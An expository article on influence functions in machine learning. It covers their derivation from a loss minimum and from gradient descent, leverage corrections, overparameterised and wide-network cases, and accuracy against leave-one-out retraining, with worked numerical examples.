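# Influence functions: when they predict the effect of removing training data, and when the two training runs they compare diverge

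## What influence functions estimate

An influence function estimates, without refitting the model, how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given less weight or removed. The idea comes from statistics. In machine learning, the data points are training examples, and the change of interest is usually in one prediction. People use the estimates to look for mislabelled examples and to trace a strange prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

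Influence functions estimate what a model would have done if it had been trained without example k. In principle, leave-one-out retraining gives the exact answer: delete the example, train again, and compare the two models. Doing this for each of n examples takes n full training runs, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang worked with a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. That model is small by current standards, but retraining it without each image in turn would still take 55,000 runs.

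Influence functions originated in statistics. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo, noted that omitting an observation amounts to giving it weight zero. Jaeckel instead reduced the weight slightly and considered the limit as the reduction went to zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the same derivative to study how robust an estimate is to small changes in the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, built a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook (1986) nevertheless thought that for diagnostics based on reweighting cases the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help".

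### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. For each training example i, a loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how far the model's output is from the right one. The aim of training is a θ that makes the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(θ).

The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of L, and it points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly steps in the opposite direction: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where the learning rate η scales the step. At a minimum θ*, the gradient is zero because the gradients of the individual examples, which are generally nonzero, cancel. Removing an example generally leaves a nonzero sum, so the parameters have to move to reach a new minimum, and how far they move depends on the curvature of the loss.

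The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue h is the curvature in that direction, so moving a distance s from θ* along it changes the loss by about hs²/2. The loss rises steeply if h is large and barely changes if h is near zero. If h is negative, the loss falls in that direction, so θ* is not a minimum.

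The theory relies mainly on two conditions on curvature. Strong convexity means that, for some m > 0, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least m at every θ, not just at θ*. The loss then has a single minimum, and H has an inverse. A Lipschitz Hessian cannot change abruptly, because for some constant M, the Hessians at any two points θ and θ′ differ by at most M‖θ − θ′‖. If the loss is exactly quadratic, M is zero.

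A neural network's training loss is generally not strongly convex. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit every training example. Many settings of θ then fit equally well, and the curvature is zero along a path of equally good settings. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) treats it as normal for a network's Hessian to have some zero eigenvalues, in which case H⁻¹ does not exist.

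The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H and so raises every eigenvalue by λ. To make them all positive, λ has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a most negative eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet, a network for classifying images. λ would therefore have to be more than about 5, whereas the network's regularisation was of order 10⁻⁴. A common way to avoid negative eigenvalues is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in θ. For the standard losses its eigenvalues are never negative, so any λ > 0 is enough.

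### The derivation from the minimum

Reducing the weight on example k by ε changes the training objective from L(θ) to L(θ) − εℓ_k(θ). At ε = 1/n the k-th term disappears, leaving the loss on the other examples. The sum still has a factor of 1/n instead of 1/(n−1), but a constant factor does not change the minimiser. We write θ(ε) for the minimiser of the new objective, so θ(0) = θ*. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses this convention. Koh and Liang add weight instead of subtracting it, so their formulas have the opposite sign.

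At the minimum of the reweighted loss the gradient vanishes:

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 this requires that training really did reach a stationary point. The implicit function theorem now comes in. If the loss has continuous second derivatives and H is invertible, then for small ε the equation has exactly one solution near θ*, and the solution moves smoothly with ε. It is therefore legitimate to differentiate the equation with respect to ε:

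[H(θ(ε)) − ε∇²ℓ_k(θ(ε))] dθ/dε = ∇ℓ_k(θ(ε)).

Setting ε = 0 removes the second term in the bracket and leaves dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ_k, with everything evaluated at θ*. This derivative is the response. Extending it along a straight line gives the influence estimate:

θ(ε) − θ* ≈ εH⁻¹∇ℓ_k, with ε = 1/n for removal.

The straight-line approximation is good if neither the curvature nor the gradient of example k changes much between θ* and the new minimum. A Lipschitz Hessian allows the error to be bounded, as it does for logistic regression. Keeping the term −ε∇²ℓ_k in the bracket gives the Newton step at ε = 1/n, because the bracket is then the Hessian of the remaining data. The Newton step differs from the influence estimate by an amount of order ε². Koh and Liang derive the expression with this term from a Taylor expansion of the same stationarity condition, then drop the term.

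Textbook derivations assume strong convexity, but Schioppa and colleagues proved that the formula only needs an invertible Hessian at θ*. The reweighted loss then has a stationary point near that of the original loss, and H⁻¹∇ℓ_k is the correct derivative. They could not prove that retraining reaches this point. Strong convexity ensures that it does, because the reweighted loss then has only one stationary point. Without strong convexity, the formula may correctly describe a minimum that no training run reaches.

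Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h, the predicted shift is εg/h, where g is the component of ∇ℓ_k in that direction. The parameters move towards higher loss on example k, as one would expect when it is removed, and for a given g they move furthest where the curvature is small. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples, whose loss rises little when the parameters move in a flat direction.

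Damping changes the shift to εg/(h + λ). Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula is the exact derivative for a different problem, minimising L(θ) − εℓ_k(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖². The added term penalises any departure from the trained parameters. A large λ therefore improves numerical stability but makes the predicted changes smaller than those that retraining without the penalty would produce.

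### The derivation from gradient descent

The implicit function theorem identifies an end point and leaves out the path. A second derivation follows the path. Start two runs of gradient descent at θ*, one on the full loss and one on L − εℓ_k, with the same learning rate. The full-data run does not move, because its gradient is zero. The other run follows

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η[∇L(θ(t)) − ε∇ℓ_k(θ(t))].

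Let δ(t) = θ(t) − θ* be the gap between the runs after t steps. Two approximations make it tractable. The first is ∇L(θ* + δ) ≈ Hδ, which uses the fact that ∇L(θ*) = 0 and treats the curvature as constant over the gap; with a Lipschitz Hessian the error is at most M‖δ‖²/2. The other is to hold ∇ℓ_k at its value at θ*. That error is proportional to ε times the gap, so while the gap is itself of order ε the error is of order ε². Substituting both gives

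δ(t+1) = (I − ηH)δ(t) + ηε∇ℓ_k, with δ(0) = 0.

Every step adds the same small push, ηε∇ℓ_k, and multiplies all the earlier pushes by I − ηH. After T steps the gap is

δ(T) = ηε[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(T−1)]∇ℓ_k.

This is a geometric series, and it is easiest to sum one eigenvector at a time. In a direction with eigenvalue h and gradient component g, the gap after T steps is

εg[1 − (1 − ηh)^T]/h.

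The power shrinks to zero exactly when |1 − ηh| < 1, which means h is positive and η is below 2/h. For this to hold in every direction, every eigenvalue of H must be positive and η must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The gap then converges to εg/h in each direction, or εH⁻¹∇ℓ_k overall, which is the same answer as before and doesn't depend on the learning rate.

The same expression also gives the gap when the condition fails. If h = 0, the pushes accumulate without shrinking, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, as εgηT. If h is negative, the gap grows exponentially. If h is positive but η is above 2/h, the gap switches sides of εg/h at every step and lands further from it each time. These results assume that g is not zero, because example k gives no push in a direction where it has no gradient. Once the gap is large, the linearisation behind the recursion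 is no longer reliable.

Even where the series converges, it can converge slowly. A direction of curvature h needs on the order of 1/(ηh) steps, so nearly flat directions converge last. Before then, the shift after T steps is roughly εgηT, however small h is. Stopping early therefore resembles damping with λ of about 1/(ηT), since in both cases the flattest directions move much less than εg/h. The influence function describes the shift at convergence, which a run that stops early may not have reached.

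In practice, the series also avoids the need to form or invert H. For a network with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries, and inverting a p × p matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. LiSSA, one of the standard algorithms, instead runs essentially this recursion, estimating the product of H with a vector from a small batch of data at each step. Zhu and Cangelosi give its convergence condition as ‖I − αA‖ < 1, where A is the damped Hessian and α the step size. This is the condition above with A in place of H.

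Real training rarely starts at θ*, and the Hessian and the gradient of example k both change during training. Schioppa and colleagues derived the version of the recursion that uses their actual values at each step. It reduces to the formula for δ when both are held constant. Letting them vary leads to unrolled differentiation, which computes the response by differentiating through every update.

### From parameters to predictions

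Few people care about a shift in θ for its own sake. To get the change in the loss on a test example, apply the chain rule:

ℓ_test(θ(ε)) − ℓ_test(θ*) ≈ ε ∇ℓ_testᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k.

This adds another linearisation, which requires the test loss to be close to linear over the distance the parameters move. Any other differentiable output can replace ℓ_test. A positive value means that removing example k would raise the test loss, so the example was helpful, while a negative value means it was harmful. Because H is symmetric, one can compute H⁻¹∇ℓ_test once and take its inner product with each training example's gradient to score the whole training set for a single test prediction.

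Comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can give the wrong sign for a training example's influence. Koh and Liang tested this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, leaving out H⁻¹ made every training image with the same label as the test image appear helpful and every image with the other label appear harmful. Under the full formula, many images with the same label were harmful.

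They also show how the scores can help diagnose a model's errors. After deleting all but four of the 24 children under ten from the data, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. Inspecting the fitted coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

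### What to compare an estimate with

"The model without example k" can mean more than one thing. Cold-start retraining starts again from the original initialisation without the example, while warm-start retraining continues without it from the trained parameters. Under strong convexity, both reach the same result if they run long enough, because there is only one minimum. In the overparameterised case, the results may still differ. Bae and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss with many minima, gradient descent goes to the minimum nearest its starting point, so two starting points can lead to different answers. An expansion around θ* is by construction closer to the warm start. Koh and Liang used a warm start when they tested a convolutional network, retraining for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters, which matters when comparing their result with cold-start results. Bae and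 colleagues later proposed another target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which also penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

For a cold start, both runs must also use the same initialisation and order of training batches. Otherwise the two models differ for reasons unrelated to example k, and the effect of one example among many thousands may be too small to distinguish from those other differences.

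Removing a group of examples gives a larger effect to measure than removing one. The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. In experiments in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), these sums correlated highly with the actual effects of removal but consistently understated them. With a convex loss, one reason to expect understatement is that the formula uses the Hessian of the full data. Deleting a group also removes the curvature it contributed, and with less curvature the parameters move further. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, neither the correlation nor the understatement has to hold in general. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares language models trained on all the data with models trained without an entire category of it, and includes only test items that the full model learned and the filtered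 model did not. It scores methods by precision at k, the share of relevant examples among the k that a method ranks highest (k here is a cut-off, not the removed example).

More often the score is a correlation between predicted and actual changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Neither depends on the scale of the predictions. If every prediction were half the true change, both would equal 1, so neither shows how much influence functions understate the effect of removing a group. One or two extreme pairs can also change Pearson correlation a lot, but they usually affect Spearman correlation much less.

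Either score depends on which examples are tested. Koh and Liang tested their digit classifier on the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, whereas Bae and colleagues deleted 20 examples at random. Most randomly chosen examples have effects close to zero, and when effects are nearly equal, a little noise in retraining is enough to change their order.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests influence estimates by removing many training examples at once. To compute it, one trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and records an output, such as the loss on a test example. The predicted output for a subset is the full model's output plus the estimated effects of removing each example left out. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one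 no better than chance. Because each subset leaves out many examples, a high LDS is evidence that the summed estimates rank the subsets correctly, but the estimate for any individual example can still be poor.

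## Least-squares regression: a case that can be checked by hand

In least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same at every θ, and the retrained model has an exact formula. Any error in the influence estimate therefore can't come from curvature changing as θ changes.

### Removing one number from an average

A model with one parameter θ is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. Without the 10, it is lowest at θ = 2.5, so removing the 10 shifts θ by −1.5. The influence estimate uses the Hessian, H = 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 10 at θ = 4, which is 4 − 10 = −6. The 10 has weight ε = 1/5 in the average, so the predicted shift is −1.2, a fifth smaller than the actual shift.

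The formula keeps the removed example's gradient fixed at −6, but the gradient changes as θ moves further from 10, reaching −7.5 at θ = 2.5. A fifth of −7.5 is −1.5, the right answer. The error can also be explained by the curvature. The formula uses a curvature of 1, but the four remaining losses, still divided by five, have a curvature of 0.8. Dividing the formula's −1.2 by 0.8 also gives −1.5.

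The error builds up over the steps of gradient descent. Suppose we start at θ = 4, drop the 10 and use η = 0.5. The actual gap from 4 then follows δ(t+1) = 0.6δ(t) − 0.6, where the coefficient of δ(t) is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The linearised recursion uses the full-data curvature, which gives δ(t+1) = 0.5δ(t) − 0.6.

| Step | Actual gap | Linearised gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.9 |
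| 3 | −1.176 | −1.05 |
| Limit | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The first step agrees exactly because it starts from θ = 4, where the gradient really is −6.

With a larger learning rate there may be no limit to compare. Since H = 1, the linearised recursion diverges above η = 2. So does the full-data run, unless it starts at exactly 4, because each step multiplies its distance from 4 by 1 − η. The run without the 10 has the factor 1 − 0.8η, which keeps it stable up to η = 2.5. At η = 2.2, starting from θ = 0, the full-data run goes to 8.8, −1.76 and 10.9, while the run without the 10 goes to 4.4, 1.06 and 3.60 and eventually settles at 2.5. The gap between them grows without limit, even though both losses have a single minimum and the formula still gives −1.2. (If the second run averaged over four numbers instead of dividing by five, its curvature would be 1 again and it would diverge above η = 2 as well.)

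### The leverage correction

The factor of 0.8 is a special case of a general result. Suppose a linear model predicts y from a vector of inputs x as xᵀθ, with loss ½(y − xᵀθ)². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n input vectors, and let A = XᵀX, so that H = A/n. If e is the residual y − xᵀθ* of example k, the gradient of its loss is −ex, and the influence estimate of the shift is

−A⁻¹xe.

Deleting the example changes A to A − xxᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

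(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹/(1 − h), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x.

Multiplying both sides by x gives (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h), and so the actual shift is

−A⁻¹xe/(1 − h).

The influence estimate is therefore the actual shift multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes leverage as a measure of whether x is an outlier among the other inputs. In the example of the mean, every input is 1, so h = 1/5.

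A Newton step avoids this error because it uses the Hessian of the remaining data, (A − xxᵀ)/n, which gives the second expression directly. A Newton step moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The least-squares loss is already quadratic, so one step reaches the true minimum, no matter how many examples we remove. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) points out a drawback, which is that each new set of removed examples needs its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions reuse a single one.

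A linearised prediction of the loss can be wrong even when the parameters are exactly right. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) separates this error from the error in the parameters for the removed example's own loss. For the 10, with e = 6 and h = 0.2, the influence function predicts that the loss rises by e²h = 7.2. The Newton step, which gives the exact parameters here, predicts a rise of e²h/(1 − h) = 9. The actual rise is ½(7.5² − 6²) = 10.125, and the remaining difference of 1.125 comes from the curvature of the loss between the old and new parameters.

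How much the correction matters depends mainly on the ratio of parameters to examples. When A is invertible, the leverages of all the examples add up to p, so their average is p/n. With 10,000 examples, the average shortfall is 0.1% for 10 parameters and 50% for 5,000. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, multiply each estimate by 1/(1 − h), which adds little computation. They found that uncorrected estimates for logistic regression also worsened as p approached n, and recovered under strong regularisation, which lowers the leverages.

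Influence estimates would still rank the examples correctly if every example had the same leverage, but a single outlier can make the ranking wrong. For example, the least-squares line through the origin for the points (1, 1) and (10, 0) has a slope of 1/101, or about 0.01. Removing the second point raises the slope to 1, a change of 0.99, while the influence estimate is 0.0098. The second point has a leverage of 100/101, so the estimate is only about 1% of the actual change. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), a point's influence score tends to zero as 1/s² when its inputs are multiplied by an ever larger factor s. The fitted line passes so close to such a point that its residual is almost zero, and the influence function therefore estimates a small effect.

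Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, used this to dispute the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. In one of their examples, the influence function ranks one point highest, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction more. The common view is still reasonable when p is much smaller than n and no input is extreme. But people looking for the most influential example are often looking for such an outlier, and a high correlation over the whole dataset doesn't show that the top of the ranking is right.

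Even after correcting for each example's leverage, the effects of removing examples one at a time do not generally add up to the effect of removing them together. If we add a second 10 to the five numbers, the mean becomes 5. Removing one 10 then moves the mean by −1, while removing both moves it by −2.5. The two influence estimates sum to only −1.67. Hu and colleagues show that removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. This ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, so near-duplicates can have a large combined effect even when removing any one of them changes little. Removing two examples can also change a prediction less than removing just one of them. The corrected effects add up if xᵢᵀA⁻¹xⱼ is zero for every pair in the group.

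### More parameters than examples

If a linear model can fit any labels exactly, every leverage is 1 and every residual is zero, so the corrected formula becomes 0/0. For example, suppose a model has three parameters and two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 0) with y₁ = 1 and x₂ = (1, 1, 0) with y₂ = 3.

When gradient descent starts at (0, 0, 0), every step is a combination of x₁ and x₂, so the third parameter stays at 0. Gradient descent therefore reaches (1, 2, 0), the only vector of the form (a, b, 0) that fits both examples. This is also the minimum-norm solution, the shortest vector that fits them. Without the second example, every step is a multiple of x₁, and gradient descent reaches (1, 0, 0). Cold-start retraining therefore shifts the parameters by (0, −2, 0).

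The influence estimate is zero because the second example has no residual at (1, 2, 0), so its gradient is the zero vector. H also has no inverse, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives as the theoretical reason why influence functions break down for deep networks. Damping would make H invertible, but the estimate here would still be a matrix times zero. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) proved the general version in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*. If a model fits every example exactly and an exact fit minimises each example's loss, any update built from loss gradients at the trained parameters changes nothing, apart from any random noise the method adds. An exact fit does minimise squared loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only approaches its minimum as the outputs grow without bound, so the gradients of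 well-fitted examples are small but not exactly zero.

Warm-start retraining also leaves the parameters unchanged. At (1, 2, 0) the model already fits the first example, so the remaining loss is zero and gradient descent makes no update. The influence estimate therefore matches warm-start retraining exactly and misses the entire cold-start change. On a new input (0, 1, 0), the original and warm-started models both predict 2, while the cold-started model predicts 0.

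The first example determines only the first parameter, so retraining leaves the other two at their starting values. Both are zero in the cold start, but in the warm start one of them is 2, solely because of the deleted example. A cold start from (0, 0, 5) would end at (1, 0, 5). "The model without example 2" therefore depends on where training starts as well as on the remaining data.

The true derivative with respect to the second example's weight is also zero here. With any positive weight on that example, however small, gradient descent from zero still converges to (1, 2, 0), though smaller weights take longer. At a weight of zero, the end point jumps to (1, 0, 0). At convergence, no derivative of any order can predict that jump, so the error does not come from using a linear approximation. If training stops early, the end point changes smoothly with the weight, because a lightly weighted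 example is then only partly fitted.

Formulas that account for the starting point can still avoid retraining. Block and colleagues define the right result of a deletion as the simplest model that fits the remaining data, which they take to be the minimum-norm solution for a linear model. They show that projecting the old parameters onto the span of the remaining inputs gives this solution. In the example, the projection turns (1, 2, 0) into (1, 0, 0). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) resolves the 0/0. The retrained model's error on the omitted example k is the k-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y divided by the k-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For the second training example this gives 2/1 = 2, which is correct because (1, 0, 0) predicts 1 and the label is 3.

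Block and colleagues also trained a small network on points from a sine curve together with some false points, all labelled 1.5, then tried to undo the false points' effect. After 1,000 passes of ordinary gradient descent on the true points alone, the largest deviation from the sine curve was still 1.58 (median of 20 trials). Their method, which also pulls the parameters towards a smaller norm, reduced this to 0.84. As in the linear case, continued training did not easily move this nonlinear network away from a solution that already fitted the remaining data.

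Adding a penalty on parameter size, (c/2)‖θ‖², to the sum of the two losses in the example restores a unique minimum. Unlike damping, this penalty is part of training, so it also affects the retrained model. The residuals are no longer zero, and warm and cold starts reach the same solution. The influence estimate is again 1 − h times the actual shift, where h is now xᵀ(A + cI)⁻¹x. For the second example, the estimate is 84% of the actual shift at c = 10, 40% at c = 1 and 8% at c = 0.1, so a weak penalty makes the formula well defined but not accurate.

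### Very wide networks

These results extend to some neural networks because a sufficiently wide network can train almost linearly. Each parameter then moves so little from its initial value that the output stays close to its first-order expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

With squared loss, this is linear regression on the gradient vector ∇f(x; θ₀) instead of the input x, with far more parameters than examples. The inner products between the training examples' gradient vectors form an n × n matrix K, the neural tangent kernel. *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry* (2019) explains that, under suitable assumptions, sufficiently wide networks converge to the minimum-norm interpolating solution for this kernel, which is the same kind of solution as (1, 2, 0).

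The leverage correction also applies here. With a penalty of weight c, the leverage h of example k is the k-th diagonal entry of K(K + cI)⁻¹. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) divides each residual by 1 − h to get the error on each example when it is left out, using only a single fit, and uses these errors to estimate how well wide networks generalise.

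Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, proved that the kernel calculation matches real retraining for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only the first layer trains, and the penalty is on distance from the initial parameters. If the layer is wide enough and the initial weights are small enough, then with high probability the kernel calculation of the effect of removing an example is as close as one likes to the effect of retraining the network without it. The required width grows at least as the eighth power of n, so a network that met the requirement for thousands of images would be far too wide to train.

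Their experiments worked at much smaller widths. They trained on 5,000 images from two classes, either handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10. For the 40 most influential training images, they compared the predicted effect on test loss with the actual effect.

| Images | Hidden units | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 |
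| MNIST | 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

These figures are for the kernel's exact leave-one-out formula. The usual estimate with H⁻¹ does worse. Zhang and Zhang proved that, apart from a term that is usually small, its error is at least a fraction κ/(κ + c) of the true effect, where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of K and c is the penalty. This is because the leverage is never below κ/(κ + c). As c goes to zero, the fraction goes to 1, so the estimate misses nearly all of the effect. In the three-parameter example κ is 0.38, so at c = 0.1 the bound is 79%, and the actual shortfall is 92%. Zhang and Zhang also found larger relative errors for training images with few similar neighbours, as expected if leverage measures how unusual an input is.

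How far these results apply to the networks people use depends on whether those networks train almost linearly. Park and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an attribution method for large models on a linearised network of this kind. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, argue that attention, the main component of language models, prevents this. They passed the inputs through a simplified attention step before a two-layer ReLU network. Without that step, the network approached its kernel limit as they widened it, but with it, the distance from the limit grew with width on CIFAR-10 and did not fall steadily on MNIST. In their analysis, attention cubes the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs, and reaching the limit would take a width above 10²⁴ for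 MNIST and 10²⁹ for CIFAR-10.

However, the simplified step differs from a language model's attention because it has no trained parameters and mixes whole training images rather than the tokens of a single text. The width figures also rest on a concentration inequality, which gives an upper bound on the deviation from the limit. Such bounds normally show what width is sufficient, not what width is necessary, so the experiments are better evidence. Finally, deriving the influence function from a minimum doesn't require training to be almost linear. If attention does keep networks away from the kernel limit, Zhang and Zhang's guarantee no longer covers them, but an influence estimate could still be accurate for a small change around a well-behaved minimum.

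## Logistic regression: how convexity and smooth curvature bound the error

Logistic regression is a simple, widely used model whose loss curvature changes with its parameters. For a label y that is 0 or 1, the predicted probability that y = 1 is q = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true label. The gradient of this loss is (q − y)x and its Hessian is q(1 − q)xxᵀ. The factor q(1 − q) is 1/4 when q = 1/2 and falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. It is never negative, so the loss is convex, and if the inputs are bounded, the Hessian is Lipschitz.

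An influence estimate can be wrong here because it includes the removed examples' curvature, as in least squares, and because it ignores how the remaining examples' curvature changes as θ moves. A Newton step corrects the first error but not the second, so comparing both estimates with retraining shows how large each error is.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, every input is 1, and five examples have the label 1 and five the label 0. The best θ is 0, where q = 1/2, each example labelled 0 has a gradient of 1/2, and H = 1/4. If we remove k of the examples labelled 0, retraining gives θ = ln(5/(5 − k)), the influence estimate is 0.2k, and the Newton step is 2k/(10 − k).

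| Zeros removed | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.333 | 1.609 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | no minimum |

For a single removal, the influence estimate is 10% too small and the Newton step is 0.4% too small. The Newton step is especially accurate here because the model starts at q = 1/2, where q(1 − q) peaks and so changes slowly. If all five zeros are removed, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so the retrained model has no finite parameters.

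### Predictions against retraining

When Koh and Liang retrained their digit model without each of the 500 most influential images in turn, the predicted and actual changes in loss on a misclassified test image matched closely. They report the same pattern for other test images. Removing one image is a favourable case because each carries only 1/55,000 of the weight. The estimates also stayed accurate when Koh and Liang approximated H⁻¹ from random examples, using ten repeats of 5,000 steps with one example per step. A single repeat gave noisier results but still found the most influential images.

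Removing a quarter of the data is a much larger change. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Liang and two co-authors chose groups they expected to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. They used five datasets, including one of hospital readmissions with 127 features and one of spam emails with 3,289. For most of the datasets they made 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value or a label, some were clusters of similar examples, and others had large predicted influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out.

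The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even where the predictions were far too small. The predictions understated the actual effects except for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example. The curvature of the test loss can explain this exception. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so a linear prediction understates increases in the loss and overstates decreases. For decreases, this overstatement counteracts the error from underestimating how far the parameters shift.

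Newton steps came much closer than influence estimates to the retrained results on the four datasets where the paper compares them, although their error was larger on hospital readmissions than on the other three. Most of the influence estimates' error therefore came from still counting the removed examples in the curvature, and relatively little came from the curvature changing as the parameters moved.

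A good ranking is not mathematically guaranteed. The paper constructs a dataset of 120 points in 60 dimensions and selects the pairs of points for which the influence estimate and the Newton step differ most in direction. For a suitably chosen test input, the two estimates are nearly uncorrelated across these pairs and sometimes have opposite signs. Because the pairs were chosen to make the estimates disagree, they do not show that ordinary groups behave this way. But the ranking was also weaker for one kind of naturally occurring group. In a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, grouping the examples by the crowdworker who wrote them gave correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

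### The older guarantee

Several papers have proved that the Newton step is accurate for convex models, and Rubinstein and Hopkins summarise their common form. From here on, k is the number of removed examples and d the number of parameters (p in earlier sections), as in the published results. The constants apply to the sum of the remaining losses instead of their average:

- C_Lip limits how fast the Hessian changes: between two points it changes by at most C_Lip times their distance.
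- C_ℓ is the length of the longest gradient of any single example at θ*.
- C_op is the largest value that the norm of the inverse Hessian takes at any θ. A finite C_op means that the loss is strongly convex everywhere, with curvature of at least 1/C_op.

The distance between the Newton step's end point and the retrained parameters is then O(C_Lip C_op³ k² C_ℓ²).

The proof first bounds the gradient of the remaining loss at θ*. The gradients of all n examples sum to zero there, so the remaining gradients sum to minus the sum of the k removed ones, which has length at most kC_ℓ. The Newton step multiplies this gradient by the inverse Hessian, so the step's length is at most C_op kC_ℓ.

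If the curvature were constant, the gradient would be zero at the end of the step. Because the curvature can change by up to C_Lip times the distance travelled, the remaining gradient can have length up to half C_Lip times the squared length of the step. This length is at most ½C_Lip C_op² k² C_ℓ². By strong convexity, a point with a gradient of length r is at most C_op r from the minimum, so the step ends at most ½C_Lip C_op³ k² C_ℓ² from the minimum.

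For average losses, the bound becomes Mk²C_ℓ²/(2n²m³), where M is the Lipschitz constant of the average Hessian and m is the lower limit on the curvature of the average loss. With the other constants fixed, the bound falls as 1/n², while the shift itself falls only as 1/n. But the bound also grows as 1/m³, so the guarantee can be weak when m is small.

For logistic regression without a penalty, m is zero. In the one-parameter example, the curvature q(1 − q) falls from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.0066 at θ = 5 and 0.000045 at θ = 10, so no positive number bounds it from below everywhere. The error bound is then infinite, even though the retrained model may be far from the flat region.

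A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² on the average loss fixes this formally, because the curvature is then at least γ. But the bound contains 1/γ³, and in the group experiments cross-validation chose γ between 0.0001 and 0.022, which puts that factor between about 94,000 and 10¹². Rubinstein and Hopkins add that the γ that predicts best typically shrinks in proportion to d/n. With that γ, the bound for a standard logistic regression is roughly k²n/d², which grows as data are added.

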